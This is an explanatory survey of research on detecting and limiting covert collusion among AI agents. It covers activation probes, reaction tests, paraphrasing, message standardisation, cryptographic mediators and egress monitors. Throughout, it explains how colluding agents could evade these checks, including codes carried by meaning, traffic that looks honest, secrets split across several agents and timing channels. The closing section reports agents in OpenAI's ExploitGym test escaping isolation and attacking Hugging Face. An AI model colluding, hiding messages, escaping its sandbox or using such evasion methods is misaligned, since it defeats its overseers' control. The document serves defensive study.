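Some monitors examine the sender's internals or the receiver's behaviour instead of trying to decode the message. These can reveal collusion even when a share of the message reveals nothing. The sender has to use something that an honest agent lacks, such as a secret instruction or a code, and this can show in its activations. The receiver has to act on the message, or the sender had no reason to send it.

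### How a probe scores an agent

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In Qwen3-32B, one of four models that Rose and colleagues tested, each list has 5,120 numbers. They recorded the activations at the end of agents' public messages, in layers near the middle of the model, and trained a probe on them to distinguish agents that were colluding on instruction from honest ones.

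The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get an agent's score. If there were three numbers instead of 5,120, with activations of 1.2, −0.5 and 0.8 and respective weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the score would be 0.72 + 0 + 0.64 = 1.36. A higher score means the activations look more like those of the colluders in the training data.

### Combining the scores of an unknown group

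A monitor with one score per agent still has to judge the group, usually without knowing which agents collude or how many. Four agents contain 11 possible colluding groups of two or more, and 20 agents contain more than a million. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every group size and every strength of signal, so they compared five:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score in the group.
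- Deception Split assumes that two of the four agents collude. It takes the average of the two highest scores and subtracts the average of the two lowest.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a small classifier that uses the average, variance and range of the scores, plus the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents in order of their scores, joins their full activations and gives the result to another classifier.
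- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

Some invented scores show why the choice matters:

| Group | Scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 2.0, 1.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| One unusual honest agent | 2.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Four colluders | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

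Peak Suspicion can't distinguish the unusual honest agent from a colluder. Deception Split can, but it misses a group in which every agent colludes. Secret sharing could produce such a group, since every agent might carry a share. The monitor would then have to compare the agents with honest agents outside the group.

Mohsin and Rahman adapted a method that doesn't assume a particular number of colluders. It gives every possible group of suspects a value:

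(average score of suspects − average score of the others) ÷ √(1/number of suspects + 1/number of others)

The monitor picks the group with the highest value. If four agents score 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0, the best single suspect has a value of 1.15, the best pair 1.80 and the best trio 1.15, so the monitor flags the first two agents. The search is fast because the best group of any size is always the agents with the highest scores. The method still needs at least one honest agent for comparison.

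### NARCBench and the blackjack test

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes trained on one kind of collusion can detect other kinds. The training part has 50 scenarios in 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. In each, four agents discuss two options in public and then vote. In half the runs, two agents have secret instructions to push the worse option and can talk privately beforehand. The researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both agents voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination.

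They then applied the probes without further training to two other sets of tasks. The first covers six kinds of work unlike committee votes, including code review, stock analysis and news writing. The second is blackjack, where one player keeps track of the cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a partner when to bet more. Each pair privately invents its own code before the game. In one game, a complaint about the weather meant the partner should sit out. The blackjack set has 20 games with a colluding pair and 20 without.

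The results varied a good deal across the five methods of combining scores, so each range below runs from the worst method to the best.

| Model | AUROC, blackjack | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.48–0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.76–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.40–0.99 | 0.56–0.72 |

The best method scored 0.99 to 1.00 on blackjack for every model, but which method was best varied by model. On GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 and Deception Split scored 0.40, which is worse than chance. An operator has to choose a method before seeing the answers, so the lower scores matter too.

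Blackjack was also the easier test at a strict threshold. With Llama-3.1-70B and a 1% false-alarm rate, Activation Alignment caught every colluding blackjack game, while the best method on the other tasks caught only 38% of collusion runs. The 1% rate is imprecise because zero false alarms in 20 honest games is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%.

The gap widened in larger groups. With eight Qwen3-32B agents, two to four of them colluding, every method still scored at least 0.99 on blackjack, but none exceeded 0.74 on the other tasks.

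AI monitors that read the table talk did much worse unless they knew what to look for. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* quotes Carissa Cullen, who co-leads the project, as saying that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every run. That was Claude without specific guidance. Rose and colleagues also tried giving it more help:

| What Claude Sonnet 5 had | Colluding games caught | False alarms |
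|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to look for anything suspicious | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| A description of the card-counting threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Examples of collusion in committees | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Examples of collusion in blackjack | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The last row shows that the messages contained usable evidence, so these codes were not perfectly hidden. The comparison with committee examples is the fairest to the probes, because they had also trained only on committees. But the probes had information that Claude lacked, because the activations came from a model that had the colluders' secret instructions in its context.

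The blackjack results suggest that this mattered. In four of the 20 games, the partner's bets didn't rise with the count, so the signalling wasn't working. The probes still ranked nearly all of the colluding games above all of the honest ones. The researchers checked that the pairs in those four games were still trying to follow their code, so the probes may have detected the attempt, but they may also have detected the instruction.

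### Collusion that nobody requested

Rose and colleagues next looked at agents that had not been told to collude. In a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, two agents review each other's work over ten rounds, but a software bug stops them from sending enough text for a proper check. Some agents approve the work anyway. The researchers labelled 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. Sorted Concatenation separated these rounds from the rest with an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment with 0.64, while the other three methods did no better than chance.

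Claude Sonnet 5 found openly stated collusion in the agents' justifications and reflections from only 2 of the 229 rounds. A monitor that waits for agents to admit a plan would miss almost all of these cases. Some may not have involved a plan, though, because a round counted as collusive if at least one agent improperly approved work. Rose and colleagues say some agents may just have shown poor judgement.

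Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on the episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. It performed at chance (AUROC 0.50), whereas a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly. Rose and colleagues had generated new episodes with a different model, so the agents in the two tests may have behaved differently. Probes trained on instructed collusion did not work well in either test on collusion that arose without instructions.

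Another experiment, based on the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents, produced too few cases to answer the question. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents in total posted a solution on a shared message board for others to use.

### Detecting the instruction or the decision

In NARCBench, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent does. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent then decides. Mohsin and Rahman tested this with new versions of the 50 committee scenarios, in groups of three to eight agents. They scored each discussion before the vote and included failed attempts.

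Mohsin and Rahman's most important addition was a set of refusers, agents that received the same secret instruction as the colluders plus a sentence stating that they had decided not to go along. The refusers turned down the colluders' invitation in private. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

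Including refusers among the honest examples when training the probe raised the AUROC to 1.00, but the refusers' prompts still contained the extra sentence. Mohsin and Rahman therefore ran the same public messages through the model again without the instruction, the extra sentence or the private messages in the context. The AUROC on the new activations fell to 0.61.

Three further tests gave smaller drops, with AUROCs of 0.75 on code review, 0.77 with a larger Qwen model and 0.80 with a Mistral model. Some of each drop could come from testing the probe on a kind of input that was not in its training data. But the probe also flagged 59% of the groups whose members had the instruction but never acted on it, which supports the same conclusion.

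Mohsin and Rahman tested whether activations contain the decision itself by giving agents the instruction and telling them that going along was their own choice. They counted an agent as joining only if it both agreed in private and voted for the colluders' option. By that count, 674 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on these two groups can't rely on the instruction, because both groups had it.

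| Comparison | AUROC, probe trained on instructed agents | AUROC, probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join and agents that refused | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The free-choice probe kept more of its accuracy without the instruction, so the activations seem to contain some information about the decision. But the probe wasn't good enough to use as an alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its best version caught 45% of collusion attempts, while the probe trained on instructed agents caught 86%. More training examples didn't help. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated honestly in private.

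Rose and colleagues don't mention these results, but they do discuss the risk that a probe might respond to the prompt. They varied the wording of the instructions and gave all agents in a run the same final request. They also trained a probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it couldn't. None of this rules out Mohsin and Rahman's explanation, because the colluders still had their instruction in context and neither half of the honest agents had one.

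A probe that detects instructions can still be useful. An operator can read its own prompts, but an attacker may have slipped an instruction into a document that an agent later read. If the agent refused the instruction, an alarm would be a false positive for collusion, but it would still alert the operator to the attack.

### Goals trained into the weights

An agent could also have a collusive goal without any instruction to collude in its context. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of a model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed, and another copy on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. Given the same honest prompts in a pilot, the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time and the second never did.

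The probe trained on instructed agents separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe with 0.93. They scored 0.99 and 0.89 on public messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the option. Neither probe was trained on fine-tuned agents, so they can't only be detecting the text of an instruction.

Turning the scores into alarms was harder. With a threshold set to give 1% false alarms on the earlier discussions, the first probe flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest training and 28% of those with the original model. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the goal. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes might have detected the colluders' writing style rather than a goal.

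### What a probe could detect in a split message

Nobody has published a test of probes on secret shares, but these results suggest that probes might help when the agents' messages reveal little. In 57% of Mohsin and Rahman's collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. The best detector they could build from the agents' public positions caught none of these attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the probe trained on instructed agents caught 77%. A well-hidden share would also leave little evidence in the text, but splitting a secret over more messages doesn't remove an instruction from an agent's activations.

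Some agents in a split would be easier to detect than others. The agent that computes the shares has to process the secret and the plan, but an agent that is only asked to include a number in a report may have no collusive goal, so a probe might find nothing unusual. The agents that compute and combine the shares are therefore better targets for monitoring than those that pass them along.

Probes also need the activations of every agent they monitor. According to Oxford Engineering, probes take fairly little compute and are fairly simple to run, and developers have the necessary access to their own models, as does anyone who runs a model with public weights. But a company whose agents deal with another company's agents can normally access only its own agents' activations.

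### Comparing the partner with an outsider

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, by Kevin Denamganaï, describes a test that needs records of prompts but not activations. Suppose two agents have agreed that the first letter of a message carries an instruction. If a monitor rewords the message without changing its meaning, the partner may act differently, while an agent that doesn't know the code should act as before.

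The test runs on stored records:

1. The monitor takes a prompt that the partner actually received and makes a second version in which the other agent's latest message has new wording.
2. It gives each version to fresh copies of the partner's model several times and records the actions they choose.
3. It repeats this with an outsider, which is the same model in the same role, with the public history but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
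4. For each listener, it calculates the total variation distance between the actions under the two wordings. It then subtracts the distance between two sets of replies to the unchanged message, because replies vary somewhat even when nothing has changed.
5. It subtracts the outsider's result from the partner's. The difference is the gap.

Suppose the partner keeps its price in all five replies to the original message, but in only one of five after the rewording. The distance is 0.8. If two sets of replies to the original differ by 0.2, subtracting that gives a corrected distance of 0.6. If the outsider's replies never change, the gap between partner and outsider is also 0.6.

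Denamganaï used the simulated market from Agrawal and colleagues' auction study, with three buyers and three sellers. A script wrote one seller's messages, which were short remarks about the market. In the markets with a code, a remark starting with S meant that a second seller should keep its price, and one starting with L meant that it should lower the price. Each condition had ten markets, and the test replayed 40 moments from them.

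| Condition | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.04 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | −0.13 to 0.10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.53 | 0.30 to 0.74 |

The last two rows come from the same ten markets, so there were five market conditions. The gap was large whenever there was a code and near zero otherwise. The outsider reacted slightly when the first seller openly stated its intention, so it wasn't just ignoring the messages.

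A monitor that read only the scripted seller's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. A monitor that also read the other sellers' messages flagged nine of the ten markets where no seller had instructions to collude, because those other sellers talked openly about minimum prices. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, since Agrawal and colleagues' work suggests that sellers who can talk may start to coordinate without instructions.

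These results show that the test can detect a code that the partner follows. They don't show that it would catch a code that agents invented themselves, since the experimenter supplied this one and chose a feature that rewording destroys. A gap also doesn't show that the private convention it reveals has a harmful purpose. Two honest agents could produce a gap if they were instructed to treat messages that start with a certain word as urgent.

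The test can't detect codes carried by what a message is about. If a complaint about the weather means "sit out", as in the blackjack game, it still means that after a faithful rewording. The partner acts the same way, so the gap stays near zero. Paraphrasing messages as a defence fails against these codes for the same reason.

### Reaction tests on several shares

The test can miss a share for the same reason. If the share appears as plain digits in a report, a rewording that keeps the meaning will also keep the digits. The test works better on shares hidden in the choice of words.

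A test on one sender can work, but only if it replays the moment when the receiver has every share and is about to use them. If the receiver needs three shares, it can't act on the secret after the first or second, so replaying those moments reveals nothing. Once it has all three, destroying any one prevents it from recovering the secret, and its behaviour may change.

Spare shares can hide the effect even then. In the worked example, any two of the shares 0, 4 and 8 are enough to recover the secret 7. If a rewording makes the second share unreadable, the receiver uses the first and third and acts as it would have anyway. The same is true if only the first or only the third is destroyed, so a monitor that tests the senders one at a time would clear all three. To change the receiver's action, the monitor has to destroy two shares in the same replay. In general, with *n* shares and a threshold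 of *t*, it has to destroy *n* − *t* + 1.

Denamganaï's test edits only the latest message, but the paper lists as future work an extension that would reword every message the receiver has read. With that extension, the monitor wouldn't have to guess which messages carry shares. It would learn that the receiver depends on the exact wording of something it has read, but would need further replays to find out which senders were involved.

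### What a message is worth to someone who knows the code

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues propose a related measure, the steganographic gap, in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026). An auditor chooses a question with a known answer and compares how much useful information a message gives to a Receiver, which knows the code, and to a Sentinel, which doesn't.

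Suppose the Receiver and the Sentinel are each predicting whether a company will accept an offer, and without the message each would be right half of the time. If the message raises the Receiver's accuracy to 90% and the Sentinel's to 55%, it gives the Receiver a 35-point advantage. The formal measure makes the same comparison using information instead of percentage points.

Denamganaï notes that this measures whether an agent can decode a message, not whether it acts on it. The auditor also has to ask about the subject of the hidden message. If the message concerns a password and the question concerns a price, the gap will be near zero. Anwar and colleagues suggest that future versions might avoid this problem by giving the Receiver and the Sentinel many prompts and looking for systematic differences between their replies. Such a test would have to separate hidden information from ordinary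 differences in style or ability.

To detect a split message, the auditor would have to give both the Receiver and the Sentinel enough shares at once. In the odd-or-even scheme, even a Receiver that knows the rule learns nothing from one or two of the three bits, so the gap is zero. With all three bits, the Receiver always gets the answer, while a Sentinel that doesn't know the rule can only guess. If the Sentinel works out the rule, the gap disappears again, but then the monitor can read the message.

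### Detection across organisations

A reaction test needs less access than a probe, but it still needs the partner's private prompts and a copy of its model. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem proposes a detector for monitors that have neither, such as the operator of a marketplace where several companies' agents bid for contracts.

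The detector looks for statistical links between what agents do and how events turn out over many runs. For example, if one supplier's choice of phrase predicts which supplier will win, the phrase may be a signal. The detector also checks whether shuffling the agents' identities changes the pattern, and looks for unusual wording, timing and tool use. It combines these signs into one score and sets its threshold using runs without collusion. All the result figures in the paper are placeholders for experiments not yet run, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works.

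Splitting a message would be a problem for its main measure, which relates one agent's output to the outcome. In the odd-or-even scheme, the measure would show a link only if it were calculated from all three agents' outputs together. Ghanem also considers messages spread over several sessions an unsolved problem, and suggests linking the sessions through permanent agent identities.

The paper mentions a compromise in which companies willing to cooperate would let each other query a limited, audited set of their agents' activations. A company could also run its own probes and share only the scores, but its partners would have to trust it to report them honestly.

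## Limiting what messages can carry

An operator can reduce how much hidden information messages can carry instead of trying to detect it. A channel's capacity is the most hidden information, in bits, that a message can carry on average. Limiting capacity constrains colluding agents even if no monitor notices them. The operator can also limit each channel separately, without knowing which messages carry parts of the same hidden message.

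### A leak that leaves the traffic unchanged

Monitoring alone can't rule out every leak, since a leaking agent can produce the same traffic as an honest one. In Pandey and colleagues' example, an agent reads incident reports and tells another agent which of 16 equally likely routes each incident should take. Each report also contains a private yes-or-no fact that is unrelated to the route and true half the time. Every message consists of the correct route and one extra digit, 0 or 1.

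| | Honest sender | Leaking sender |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Always correct | Always correct |
| Extra digit | A coin flip | The private fact |
| Messages that end in 1 | Half | Half |
| Information about the report | 4 bits | 5 bits |

Identifying one of 16 routes takes 4 bits, and the private fact is the fifth bit. Even if a monitor records every message and everything the receiver does, and has the correct route for each incident, it gets the same statistics from both senders, however long it watches.

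A real language model can come close to this. The sender described earlier chose among its own candidate replies, which slightly changed the mix of messages, so a monitor that knew the selection rule could detect it. Pandey and colleagues then tested a sender that corrected for the change. It still passed on the private bit in 97.7% of rounds and chose the right route about as often as the honest sender. The same monitor's AUROC on sixteen messages fell from 0.972 to 0.540.

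They also prove that when the private fact is balanced, the simpler sender's traffic changes in proportion to how much honest messages already reveal about that fact. A leaking agent is therefore harder to detect when honest agents reveal less about it.

### When an audit settles the matter

An audit of messages and correct routes can determine how much a sender leaks only if, for every route, either the route already determines everything else in the report or there is only one approved message. In the first case nothing private is left to leak, and in the second the sender has no choice of message that could carry private information. The example meets neither condition, because both the private fact and the extra digit vary within each route.

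An auditor can also compare messages with the private facts behind them. An honest sender's digit matches the fact only by chance, so with one message and the fact behind it, the best guess about which sender wrote it is right 75% of the time. Over ten messages, an honest sender matches every fact only 1 time in 1,024. But the auditor needs a trustworthy record of what each agent had read, and sharing that record discloses the private facts.

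Even this stronger audit fails if the two agents share a secret key. The sender can report the fact truthfully when a key bit is 0 and reverse it when the key bit is 1. The digit then matches the fact half of the time, as an honest digit would, but the receiver can use the key to undo the reversal. This is the odd-or-even scheme with two shares, where the key bit is one share and the digit is the other. Two colluding senders would not need a key, because each could send one share. Each sender's digits alone would show no connection to the private facts, so an auditor would have to combine both senders' digits to find that together they match the facts exactly.

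A fact that stays the same, such as a patient's diagnosis, is harder to leak repeatedly because the digit carrying it stays the same when an honest sender's would keep changing. A monitor that knows which digit to check would detect this within a few messages, unless the sender leaked the fact once and then behaved honestly.

### Reducing a message to its decision

Pandey and colleagues' remedy removes the sender's choice of wording. A trusted program reads each message, works out which route the receiver would choose, and forwards one fixed text for that route. With 16 routes and a standard rejection, the receiver can see only 17 different messages. In their test, the receiver made the same decision with and without this step in all 57,344 comparisons. A decoder that had recovered the private bit every time was right only 49.95% of the time after the program standardised the messages.

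The failure of one decoder doesn't show that a better one would fail too, but a proof covers all of them:

leakage about the private fact ≤ 2 × routing-error rate

If the sender always names the correct route, the standard message depends only on that route and reveals nothing else about the private fact. The sender can influence the message only by naming a wrong route. The model did this in 115 of 8,192 messages (1.4%), which raises the receiver's chance of guessing a balanced yes-or-no fact from 50% to at most 51.4%. The information in bits is at most twice this rise (certainty would raise the chance by one half and is worth 1 bit), so the model leaked at most 0.028 bits per message.

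A shared key doesn't weaken the bound, because a key helps the receiver interpret the sender's choices, and a correct route leaves the sender with no choices to make.

The 0.028-bit limit holds only if the private fact is equally likely to be true or false for every route. Without that condition, the limit is 0.163 bits. The receiver must also see only the standard message. Because a sender can leak more by making more errors, the operator has to keep checking routes against the correct answers.

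This is hardest for tasks with several good answers. If three routes were equally acceptable, a sender could convey up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, by choosing among them and still do the task well. To prevent this, the operator would have to add a rule that picks one route. The experiment used a small model and invented incidents with one correct route each, so it shows that the method can work but not how many real tasks it fits.

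### What rewording leaves behind

When messages must stay in ordinary language, an operator can have another model paraphrase them, a defense that looked nearly sufficient in 2023. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, built programs that hid random bits in a model's answers, had GPT-3.5 rewrite the answers, and measured how often a decoder recovered the whole hidden message. The rewritten answers almost always carried less than 2 hidden bits each, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. At that rate, a 128-bit share would need about 43 kilobytes, or roughly 7,000 words.

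That estimate applies to the hiding methods Roger and Greenblatt built and to models that are now old. They warned that more advanced models might find better methods. The estimate is also too low because their formula treated a message as completely scrambled unless every bit arrived.

Agents can also adapt to a paraphraser. Dineen and colleagues had one agent write updates on a fixed public report while another chose which of four network connections to block. Only the first agent knew which connection was malicious, and it was told to keep this confidential. After 60 rounds without paraphrasing, the second agent chose correctly 98.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

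Paraphrasing those final updates cut the accuracy to 45%. But when a paraphraser rewrote every update from the first round onward, the three pairs tested learned to communicate through it and reached 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to at least 0.8 bits per message, and 87.5% to at least 1.3. If agents could sustain those rates, a 128-bit share would take about 100 to 160 messages. Three pairs are too few to establish typical rates, but the results show that testing a paraphraser only on an existing code can overstate its effectiveness.

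An experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* compared signals hidden in different aspects of a text. The researchers trained a model to hide one bit in summaries of loan applications and to use that bit to accept or reject each loan. Then they applied a gentle paraphraser and an aggressive one. Before paraphrasing, the model's decisions were always correct, whereas the financial facts alone would have given about 70% accuracy.

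| Where the signal was | Accuracy after gentle rewriting | Accuracy after aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording and grammar | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 95–100% |

The aggressive paraphraser was much better at disrupting signals carried by formatting and wording, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one case it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones. Neither paraphraser removed the signals carried by meaning. The researchers had planted all of these signals through training, and note that signals that arise naturally might be easier to disrupt.

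Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals in the content of a model's reasoning survived ordinary paraphrasing better than keywords did. A paraphraser told what to remove blocked most of these signals, but the operator has to know or guess what to target. Paraphrasing during training is also risky because models under enough pressure can learn to get messages through the paraphraser, according to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025).

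Motwani and colleagues explain why better paraphrasing can't solve the whole problem. Agents often choose what to tell each other as well as how to word it, and a faithful paraphrase has to preserve that choice. Suppose an agent can do four jobs in any order and reports the order it chose. With 24 possible orders, the report can carry up to log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. A paraphraser that changed the order would make the report false. The monitor also may not know whether the agent had a good reason for its choice, such as a delayed delivery.

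Their theorem shows that, after ideal paraphrasing, a message can carry no more hidden information than the uncertainty in its meaning. Agents may be able to use much less than that. An operator can lower the limit by fixing the order of the jobs in advance. Like standard-form messages, this removes a choice that agents could use to hide information.

### Mediators that remove hidden choices

Cryptographers faced a similar problem in protocols for auctions, games and joint calculations. Ordinary secure protocols protect honest participants' data but don't stop dishonest participants from coordinating. Privacy usually requires participants to make random choices, for example when they encrypt a number, and a dishonest participant can replace a random choice with a hidden message. A share of a split secret is especially suitable because it already looks random.

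Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) introduced collusion-free protocols, which prevent participants from using the protocol to exchange anything beyond what the task reveals. They proved that such protocols exist for every finite task with publicly visible actions. Their construction needs physical envelopes as well as standard cryptographic assumptions, because the randomness that protects privacy over an ordinary network can also carry hidden messages.

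Alwen, shelat and Visconti (2008) replaced the envelopes with a mediator that handles every message. They built protocols for some basic two-party tasks, and Alwen, Katz and colleagues (2009) extended the approach to any joint calculation by any number of participants.

Suppose, for example, that each participant has to supply a random number from 0 to 10, and a colluder supplies 7 because that is its share of a hidden message. If the mediator adds a random number of its own and keeps the remainder after division by 11, every result from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so the receiver learns nothing about the 7. The actual protocols are more complicated because the mediator has to do this without learning the participants' private data.

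The participants have to trust the mediator to process every message, use proper randomness and not join the collusion, though they don't have to trust it with their secrets. A dishonest mediator may allow colluders to communicate, but the usual guarantees of privacy and correctness still hold.

Access control encryption, which Damgård, Haagh and Orlandi introduced in 2016, uses a related idea to enforce rules about who may send information to whom. For example, someone with top-secret clearance should not be able to send anything to someone with none, even if both want to break the rule. All encrypted messages pass through a sanitiser, which alters them without reading them. If the rules allow the message, the receiver can still decrypt it. Otherwise, the receiver learns nothing about what the sender wrote. This works only if the sanitiser follows the procedure and the two parties have no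 other way to communicate.

These protocols offer stronger guarantees than paraphrasing, but they can't be applied directly to agents' conversations. A cryptographic protocol specifies exactly what each message is for, so a mediator can randomise everything else, but a free-form report has no such specification. The protocols also don't change the task's results, so if an auction publishes every bid, for example, two bidders can still signal through the amounts. The program that standardises routes does a simpler job than a cryptographic mediator, but it reads every message, so the operator has to trust it with the contents too.

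### Measuring the capacity that remains

In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026), who works for the company Enclawed, describes a monitor for data that agents send out of a system. The monitor routes all outgoing text through one checkpoint, where it removes invisible characters, standardises spacing and common word choices, and can have a model rephrase the whole text. It can also delay messages. It accepts image and sound files that carry a digital signature from an approved source and degrades the rest.

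The monitor also tracks how much hidden information each destination may have received. A scanner estimates how many hidden bits a message could carry and subtracts them from the destination's allowance, which refills at a fixed rate. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. For example, a 128-bit share in Base64 takes 22 characters, so at 6 bits per character the monitor would subtract 132 bits. If the allowance were 100 bits, the monitor would delay or block the message.

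A ledger for each destination can help catch split messages if all the agents send through the same monitor, because shares going to one receiver count against the same allowance, whichever agent sends them. But the scanner looks for signs such as encoded strings and text that doesn't compress well. A share hidden in ordinary sentences would probably use little of the allowance, so stopping it would depend on the rewriting.

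Metere ran fifteen programs that hide random bits in text, images or sound, passed their output through the defences, and had matching decoders try to recover the bits. Metere measured the remaining capacity as the mutual information between the hidden bits and the recovered ones. If half of the recovered bits are correct, the receiver has learned nothing and the mutual information is 0. If 90% are correct, it is about 0.53 bits per hidden bit. In a small sample, chance can make a blocked channel appear to carry a little information, so Metere applied a standard correction.

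The remaining capacity was zero for every method that the monitor could block without ruining the content, except the average brightness of images, for which Metere gives an upper limit instead. A better method might still get past the monitor, so these measurements give a minimum for the remaining capacity, whereas Pandey and colleagues' proof gives a maximum.

### How a limit affects split messages

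A proven maximum on hidden information per message is especially useful against perfect secret sharing, because each share must be at least as long as the secret. Krawczyk's method gives shorter shares of long documents, but sending even those takes many messages. If an operator limits hidden information to an illustrative 0.05 bits per message, an agent needs at least 128 ÷ 0.05 = 2,560 messages to send a 128-bit share.

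| What one agent has to send | Length in bits | Minimum number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a 128-bit key | 128 | 2,560 |
| Share of a 20-byte password | 160 | 3,200 |
| Krawczyk's shorter share of a 10,000-byte document, split among five agents | 16,256 | 325,120 |

Splitting the key among four agents doesn't reduce the number of messages that each one sends. If the receiver needs all four shares, the group has to send at least 10,240 messages, compared with 2,560 for an agent that sends the whole key itself. An agent sending 50 messages a day would need more than seven weeks to send its share. If the operator changed the key every month, the old key would be useless before the receiver had all the shares.

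Unlike a local monitor, a local limit restricts each share whether or not anyone recognises it. The operator also doesn't have to restrict every agent. If the receiver needs any three of five shares, limiting three of the agents is enough, because the other two can't supply three shares.

Agents could send a key faster by splitting it into plain pieces instead. If ten agents each sent a tenth of the 128 bits, each would need only 256 messages, but a monitor that decoded one piece would learn that part of the key. Limits on individual messages therefore work best when combined with a limit on the total that reaches any one receiver.

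The bound of 0.028 bits covers only one balanced yes-or-no fact per message, but the limit must also cover long shares. A sender could encode a long share in both the timing of its routing errors and the choice of wrong route, so the relevant bound is 0.163 bits per message. At that rate, a 128-bit share needs at least about 790 messages, including about 11 errors. The honest sender would make about nine errors in the same number of messages, so the error count alone would hardly reveal the leak. If the operator could hold the error rate to 0.1%, the bound would fall to about 0.015 bits and the minimum would rise to about 8,300 messages.

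### Lost expressiveness and unrestricted channels

The strictest limits suit only simple messages. Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text, but much of what agents do for each other requires it, including writing code, explaining a plan or reporting research. An operator could use standard forms for routine decisions and allow free text only in the channels that need it, but those channels would still have a higher capacity.

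Paraphrasing keeps more of the content, but it can reduce quality and takes time. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, it hardly affected solutions to maths problems but reduced performance on general questions by 8%. They estimated that using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 would add 5% to the price and 50% to the waiting time. Code is harder to paraphrase because a weaker model may fail to identify which steps can be safely swapped. Motwani and colleagues point out that changing the meaning of messages can leave agents with different accounts of what has happened.

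Limiting the content of messages also leaves agents free to choose when to send them. If an agent can send a standard message in any of 60 seconds, its choice can carry log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits. That is more than 100 times the illustrative limit, and 22 such messages could carry a 128-bit share. Random delays reduce this capacity, while a fixed sending schedule removes it but makes urgent messages wait. Message length can also carry information, unless every message has the same length. Metere notes that an agent can always convey one bit by choosing whether to send anything.

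Shared files and tool calls need limits too, since an agent that can't hide a share in its messages may be able to hide it in a filename or a search query. Limits on approved channels also don't affect channels the operator doesn't know about, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026.

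## What has been observed in deployed systems

That message board is the best-documented case of agents coordinating without an experimenter arranging it. Two other cases bear on splitting and hidden messages. In one, agents left thousands of posts on a public wiki. In the other, people divided a hacking campaign into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's model Claude. Only the Claude case involved a product in public use. The agents in the other two cases were working on OpenAI's internal tasks, which nobody had designed to study collusion.

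### The attack on Hugging Face

From July 7, 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a particular software flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company learned that its own agents were responsible. A security alert on July 19 led staff to suspicious activity by agents taking the test. The next day, staff found stolen credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised some of the credentials from its own investigation.

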